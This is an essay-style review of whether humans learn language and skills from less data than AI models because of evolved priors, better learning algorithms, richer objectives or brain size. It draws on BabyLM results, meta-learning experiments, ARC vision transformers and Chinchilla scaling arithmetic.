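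In the BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, researchers train a language model on at most 10 million words in one track and 100 million in another. The usual test measures how often the model gives a higher probability to the correct sentence in a pair that differs in one point of grammar. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes the third round. Bazin and colleagues compared the winners of the first three rounds with models from related studies. Models trained on realistic amounts and kinds of language generally did worse than people. Training on the kind of speech children hear, instead of other text, helped in some cases but not others.

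Even these results overstate how well the models learn. Developers train them on the same text several times, and ten passes over 100 million words is a billion words of training. Only about 10% of the training text for the second round's winner was speech addressed to children, and the third round's winner in the 10-million-word track used none. The models also choose the better of two sentences, which is easier than judging one sentence on its own, as people can. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) announced a fourth round, which adds a track covering English, Dutch and Chinese. That is a fairer test of the nativist claim, which is about all human languages.

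One of the studies Bazin and colleagues reviewed tests Chomsky's example directly. Yedetore and colleagues (2023), in *How poor is the stimulus?*, trained two kinds of network on 9.6 million words from recordings of conversations with children. Both learned the surface patterns of the speech well, but the questions they formed fit the incorrect "first word" rule better than the correct one. These networks evidently lacked a bias that children have. The study can't show whether children get that bias from a prior for grammar or from a better general way of learning, and Sutskever's argument depends on which it is.

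The evidence on sounds and words is more favorable to general learning. *The Richness of Experience* (Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues, 2026) describes the infant study that Kuznetsova-Fantoni reported. The researchers recorded family life for 12 to 14 hours a day over most of eight children's first 1,000 days and trained a separate network on the speech around each child. Each network started with random weights and no knowledge of speech sounds or word boundaries. One part learned to sort the stream of speech into 20-millisecond units, and another learned to predict the next unit. The networks learned to distinguish nearly all of the 39 English speech sounds within about 15 months of simulated life and went on to learn thousands of words. On average, they reached vocabulary milestones within 22 days of the child whose home they learned from.

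That match is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers tuned several settings to each child's record, including the age at which the child knew half of the test words, so some of the agreement comes from the tuning. They also counted the network as knowing a word once it had correctly predicted the word's sounds 15 times, whereas parents reported which words their child understood. The input was cleaner than what a baby hears, because the researchers transcribed the recordings and had a computer read the transcripts aloud without background noise.

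The study's most useful finding about sample efficiency is that the network needed repetition. One child's home supplied roughly 10 million words a year, and the network needed 25 to 30 rounds of exposure a day to keep up with the child, including replays of speech from earlier days at the end of each simulated day. Sleeping brains also replay recent experience, so this may be part of how children learn so much from so little data. If so, the advantage comes from a learning procedure rather than built-in knowledge of language. However, the study did not cover grammar, where nativists have always had their strongest case.

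Linking words to things also seems possible without a prior for language. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Learns Words From a Human Baby's Perspective, Using Headcam Footage* describes a 2024 experiment in which a generic network learned to match words with objects from one child's headcam video and about 250,000 words of transcribed speech. In Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language*, child language specialist Caroline Rowland credits children's advantage over AI to the way they learn, which she describes as embodied, interactive and social. Children can point at a thing and get its name, while a model trained on recordings can't choose what it is shown. If Rowland is right, better data explains some of the gap in language, without the need for an evolved grammar or a better learning algorithm.

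### What a better learner would inherit

If Sutskever is right that people have a better learning algorithm, evolution built that too. His argument therefore counts against detailed priors for particular subjects, but not against evolution as the source of the human advantage. A better learning algorithm also fits the genomic bottleneck, since a general procedure can be short.

Sutskever suggests that evolution may have added to the human learning procedure by hard-coding emotions, which he thinks shape our value function. A value function is a running estimate of how well things are going. In the simplest version of reinforcement learning, a model learns nothing until it gets a score, which may come after thousands of steps. A value function lets the learner correct itself earlier. For example, a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. Hard-coded emotions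 would explain how teenagers can learn to drive without anyone scoring each maneuver, since they can feel right away that they are driving badly.

His evidence is a case he remembers reading about, in which a man lost his emotions after brain damage. The man still spoke well and solved puzzles, but he took hours to choose socks and made terrible financial decisions. The case resembles Elliot, a patient the neurologist Antonio Damasio describes in *Descartes' Error* (1994). After surgery for a brain tumor, Elliot scored normally on tests but made ruinous decisions. Such cases suggest that emotion matters for decisions, but they can't establish this on their own, because damage to the frontal lobes may also impair planning directly.

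Sutskever thinks emotions remain useful in a world very different from the one they evolved in because they are simple compared with what people learn. He admits that they can also mislead people, and offers hunger as a possible example, since it is a poor guide when food is abundant. But a simple signal that works almost everywhere is still an evolved prior. If frustration leads a programmer to abandon a bad approach, evolution is helping with programming, which is why the word "complicated" matters so much in his conclusion.

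Even on Sutskever's account, a value function would not close the whole gap. He says that anything a learner can do with one it can also do without one, only more slowly, and that the more fundamental problem is how badly models generalize. Inherited emotions also don't enable anyone to recognize a wrong line of code. Beginners feel comfortable with bugs that would alarm an expert, so people must learn what should make them uneasy when programming.

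## Whether AI needs built-in priors or a better learning algorithm

Even if evolution gave people useful priors, machines may not need the same ones. A prior is useful if it lets a learner do as well with less data, but it is necessary only if no learner could do so without it. Necessity is much harder to show, because a better algorithm or richer data might work just as well. Researchers have added priors to AI systems or left them out in several experiments. Most of the results are evidence that priors are useful, but few bear on whether priors are necessary.

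### Experiments that add or withhold priors

*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) introduces EMPA, a game-playing program that starts with concepts of objects, physics, agents and goals. For example, it assumes that objects affect each other only when they touch, and that some objects chase or avoid others. As it plays, it uses Bayesian inference to work out which rules best explain what has happened. It seeks out collisions it has not yet observed and plans by simulating its next moves.

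The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple video games. They drew every object as a plain colored block so that its appearance gave no clues. They measured efficiency by how many levels a player won and how few moves it took. EMPA was within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 of the games. A standard reinforcement learning agent was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22.

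This is strong evidence that the right priors can greatly reduce how much experience a learner needs, but the test suited EMPA. The program received a list of objects and their positions, so it did not have to learn to see. It also considered only rules written in the same language as the games. That still left more than 10³⁷ possible games with ten kinds of object, but the correct game was usually among them, which is not guaranteed in the real world. Assumptions about objects were also not enough by themselves, since EMPA failed at many games when the researchers replaced its exploration with random moves. Tsividis and colleagues accept that a system with less built-in structure might do as well.

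McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, tried to give a network a prior by training. They defined a huge family of artificial languages, each a set of strings that follow a rule (for example, AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on), with simple rules more common than complex ones. They trained a copy of the network on strings from one language, tested it on new strings, and adjusted the original network's starting weights so that the next copy would learn better. They repeated this over many languages, which is a form of meta-learning.

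On 56 languages held back for testing, the prepared network learned from nearly as few examples as a Bayesian program with the prior written in, while an ordinary network of the same design needed about ten times as many. The benefit almost disappeared when the networks were trained on 8.5 million words of English that parents had spoken to children. The prepared network's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, was 19.67, compared with 19.75 for the ordinary one. Preparation helped more when a small network was trained on one thirty-second of that text, lowering perplexity from 57.4 to 51.2.

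Later work disputes what the prepared network had learned. *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) tested it on strings made of some number of A's followed by the same number of B's. After training on 1,000 strings with at most 16 of each letter, the network correctly predicted where a string should end for up to 38 of each, but failed at every greater length tested. The Bayesian program had learned the rule, which works at any length. The network also overfitted when trained for longer than McCoy and Griffiths had trained it.

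Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, found that preparing a network on a single artificial language can help as much as preparing it on 5,000, if that language leads the network to develop a useful mechanism such as a counter. So the network seems to have gained a mechanism rather than a preference for simple rules. A counter is still a prior in the broad sense, but it generalizes less well than the prior McCoy and Griffiths meant to copy.

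Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, come closest to testing whether built-in priors are necessary, because they used vision transformers, which are image networks with less built-in knowledge of pictures than convolutional networks have. Experimenters had raised newborn chicks in chambers where the only object was a shape on a screen, shown from a limited range of angles, and the chicks could later recognize it from new angles. Pandey and colleagues rebuilt the chambers in a video game engine, recorded what a moving chick would see, and trained vision transformers on those images. The networks also learned to recognize the object from new angles.

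This ability therefore doesn't seem to require an innate concept of an object. But the training did use a prior, because its loss function rewarded the networks for treating images seen close together in time as similar. That assumption is very general and would take up little room in a genome.

In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025) trained a small vision transformer only on ARC, a set of puzzles in which a solver sees two to four examples of a colored grid changing and must apply the same change to a new grid. They then trained it further, briefly, on the examples in each new puzzle. Without visual priors, it solved 26.8% of new puzzles. Encoding each cell's position in two dimensions, instead of its place in one long line, raised this to 43.0%. Presenting the grids at varied positions and sizes on a larger canvas raised it to 54.5%. Several networks combined reached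 60.4%, about the same as the average person.

Li (2024) found in *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus with Vision Transformers* that a plain vision transformer fails at many ARC tasks even with plentiful training data, so this kind of network may well need some built-in sense of two-dimensional space. But ARC itself does not require one, since Hu and colleagues list a system based on the large language model Grok 4 that scored 79.6% after pretraining on a vast amount of other data. Changing the grids' positions and sizes also taught the vision transformer a prior through examples, without any change to its design.

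### Marcus and Sutton on built-in knowledge

Marcus thinks AI needs much more innate machinery. In a 2018 paper on the Go program AlphaZero, he listed ten candidates, including ways to represent objects, places, sets and causes. He argued that AlphaZero was not the blank slate its makers suggested, because they had built in a method of searching through possible moves. In 2025 he claimed that OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had vindicated him, since both do better when they can run ordinary computer code. This improvement supports combining neural networks with symbolic tools, as he advises developers to do, but it is little evidence for innate concepts, because a code interpreter contains no assumptions about objects or places.

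The reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton drew the opposite lesson in a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. He wrote that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision kept building human knowledge into their systems. This helped at first, but general methods that could use more computing power eventually did better. He concluded that developers should build in only methods that let a system discover things for itself. In a September 2025 interview with Patel, he criticized language models, which depend heavily on human text, and argued for agents that learn from the results of their own actions.

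Sutton's history concerns which methods perform best as computing power grows, which is a separate question from sample efficiency. A general method could outperform the alternatives in every case he describes and still need a million times more data than a person. His lesson is least useful where data stay scarce, as in robotics. It is also a stronger argument against priors that engineers write by hand than against priors that a search discovers. Evolution was a very large search, and the g-networks in Zador's experiments learned their compact rules through training.

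### Better objectives or a better algorithm

The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone thinks AI researchers have given too little attention to loss functions. In a December 2025 interview with Patel, he suggested that evolution gave the brain many of them, for different regions and stages of development, which together form a curriculum. For example, an infant might first learn to follow faces and only later care about what other people think.

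Drawing on work by Byrnes, Marblestone suggests how a genome could specify an objective that involves things no innate detector can recognize, such as a friend's approval. Older parts of the brain contain crude innate detectors and reactions, such as flinching at something small that scuttles. The cortex learns to predict these reactions, and its predictions generalize, so the word "spider" can come to frighten someone even when no spider is in sight. A simple inherited signal can thus become attached to a complicated learned idea.

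If Marblestone is right, developers should look for richer objectives and change them as training proceeds. The best evidence from AI comes from rewards for novelty, which helped the program Agent57 beat a standard human score on all 57 games in an Atari benchmark. But Agent57 needed billions of frames of play, so the rewards made hard games learnable but didn't make learning fast. In the BabyLM Challenge, presenting text in a planned order improved results little. This is only weak evidence against Marblestone's view, because reordering text doesn't change the loss function.

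Byrnes puts more weight on the algorithm. He guesses that the right one could train a human-level AI from scratch on a single consumer graphics card, though he bases this mainly on estimates of how much computing the brain does. He imagines giving any existing general-purpose algorithm 18 years of virtual worlds, videos and books, and then 30 hours of driving lessons. If that produced a competent driver, he argues, somebody would have done it already, because it would have been far easier than what the self-driving companies did. He concludes that the brain can do something no current algorithm can, even with the same data. His view is a reason to research new algorithms rather than build larger versions of current ones.

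The 2026 LessWrong essay cited earlier argues that AI isn't missing any major ingredient. It attributes most of the gap to priors, the brain's size and learning from imagined experience. Replying to Byrnes, its author says self-driving cars need so much data partly because their computers are small. Tesla's can hold about 32 billion parameters, thousands of times fewer than the brain's connections. The author gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing program could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, though that is still far more than 30 hours.

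The program EfficientZero V2 learns a model of a game and uses it to try out moves in simulation. After about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, its average score was above the human baseline, and it beat people on 15 games. People still beat every such program on nine, mostly games that require long exploration or patient timing. Byrnes objects that the two hours leave out the simulated practice. When people practice in their imagination, it takes up some of their limited hours, because someone playing chess in their head is not taking in much else.

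The essay advises developers to combine known techniques, including learned world models and replay of old experience, and to expect to use more computing in order to learn from less data. The plan is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that it works across the range of things people learn.

### Can larger models close the gap?

The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, and larger models need less data, so size might explain much of the human advantage. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel replies that even an infinitely large model would need only about ten times less data. His claim rests on a formula from Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 paper on a language model called Chinchilla:

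L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the model's loss in predicting the next token, N is its number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no model could remove, and A, B, a and b are constants fitted to experiments. The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D. For a fixed budget, loss is lowest when

a × A/Nᵃ = b × B/Dᵇ.

At that point the removable loss, A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ, equals (1 + b/a) × B/Dᵇ. With unlimited parameters, A/Nᵃ falls to zero, so a smaller amount of data, D′, gives the same loss when B/D′ᵇ = (1 + b/a) × B/Dᵇ. Rearranging gives the saving:

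D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

The original constants, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, give an 8.5-fold saving. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues found errors in the original fit, and their constants, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366, give a 7.1-fold saving. A, B and E drop out, so the saving is the same for compute-optimal models of every size.

But many models are not compute-optimal. Small models are cheaper to run, so developers often train them on far more text than the formula gives, and adding parameters would help these models more than it would help compute-optimal ones. The last two rows below use the 2024 constants, and the larger model has the 5 trillion parameters that Patel assumes for a leading system.

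| Starting model | Data saving with unlimited parameters |
|---|---|
| Compute-optimal, 2022 constants | 8.5-fold |
| Compute-optimal, 2024 constants | 7.1-fold |
| 5 trillion parameters, 100 trillion tokens | about 8-fold |
| 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | about 170-fold |

Enlarging the 5-trillion-parameter model to 100 trillion parameters, one for each connection in the brain, would reduce the data it needs by less than a factor of five. Patel estimates that a person takes in 200 million tokens by adulthood. The formula predicts that even an infinitely large model trained on that many tokens would only match a compute-optimal model with about 55 million parameters, less than half the size of the smallest GPT-2, trained on 1.4 billion tokens.

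So Patel is right that size alone is not enough, provided the formula holds this far outside the range of the experiments behind it. The largest model Hoffmann and colleagues used to fit the formula had about 16 billion parameters. The formula also assumes that the kind of data and the training method stay the same. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the independent writer Gwern proposes a different method, which trains very large networks on little data in unusually big steps. If that worked, the formula's constants would change.

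Patel goes further and concludes that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether". The formula can't establish this, because it compares models at equal loss, and people are worse than language models at predicting the next token. His estimate that people are thousands to millions of times more efficient compares total amounts of data without holding skill fixed. Still, that estimate is so much larger than a factor of ten that something besides size must account for much of the difference.

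### The data needed for each new skill

Patel's second argument concerns the skills developers add after pretraining. If pretraining gave models what people get from evolution and childhood, models should then learn new skills with about as little training as people need, but Patel says they need more. Companies hire specialists to help train models on tasks as narrow as converting old documents into polished Word files. A student may do a textbook problem once or twice, while a common training method has the model attempt each problem hundreds or thousands of times.

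The best reply is that models can learn quickly from text in their context window. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* says that a few examples can teach a model a new notation or a codebase's conventions, often about as efficiently as a person would learn them. This learning doesn't change the model's weights. A fair comparison would also be based on how much data a model needs to become competent, rather than the much larger amount companies pay for to make it reliable enough to sell. Patel cites hiring and spending as evidence, but no experiment in which people and pretrained models learn the same new skill.

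However, a model loses what it learns this way when the conversation ends, and this kind of learning probably depends on recombining concepts the model already has. A programmer who learns a new programming language keeps it and builds on it for years. In one experiment the essay describes, models learned to translate two little-known languages, Manchu and Kalamang, from material in their context. Ordinary models lost much of the first language when they learned the second. A version with extra memory layers, whose weights kept changing as it read, retained nearly all of it.

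Combining the two kinds of learning also seems to save data. *Learning, Fast and Slow*, presented at a 2026 machine learning conference, reports that adjusting a model's instructions along with its weights made training up to three times more sample-efficient than reinforcement learning alone. These results suggest that models lack, among other things, a good way to turn quick learning into lasting knowledge. Adding one would improve the learning algorithm without requiring built-in knowledge of objects or numbers.

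### A middle position

Evolution may have supplied a learning algorithm, its objectives and a few general priors. All three could be compact enough to pass through the genomic bottleneck. They may also depend on one another. Curiosity does little for a learner that can't build a model from what it finds, and a learner that builds good models may still learn slowly if it explores at random. EMPA needed its exploration and planning as well as its assumptions about objects. The vision transformers that matched chicks combined a general network with an objective that used the order of events in time.

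Priors and algorithms are also hard to separate, because learning can create priors. *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (2020) explains that training a network on many related tasks is, in some settings, equivalent to giving it a Bayesian prior for a new task. Evolution could have created priors in a similar way over many generations, and childhood learning does so again within a single life.

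This position's weakness is that it can accommodate almost any result. To make it testable, researchers would have to vary one component at a time, for instance by training networks with different built-in assumptions on the same objective and the same experience.

The middle position implies that developers should search for algorithms, objectives and priors jointly, and keep the priors general. Lee and colleagues (2026) tried a version of this that needs little compute. Before any language training, they trained a model on about 160 million tokens of patterns from simple grid simulations, each with its own hidden rule. The model then learned from ordinary text up to 1.6 times faster, and this preparation worked better than preparation on ten times as much web text. The patterns contained no facts about the world, so the benefit probably came from practice at inferring rules. The gain is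 tiny compared with the human advantage, but it shows that a prior containing no language can help a model learn language.
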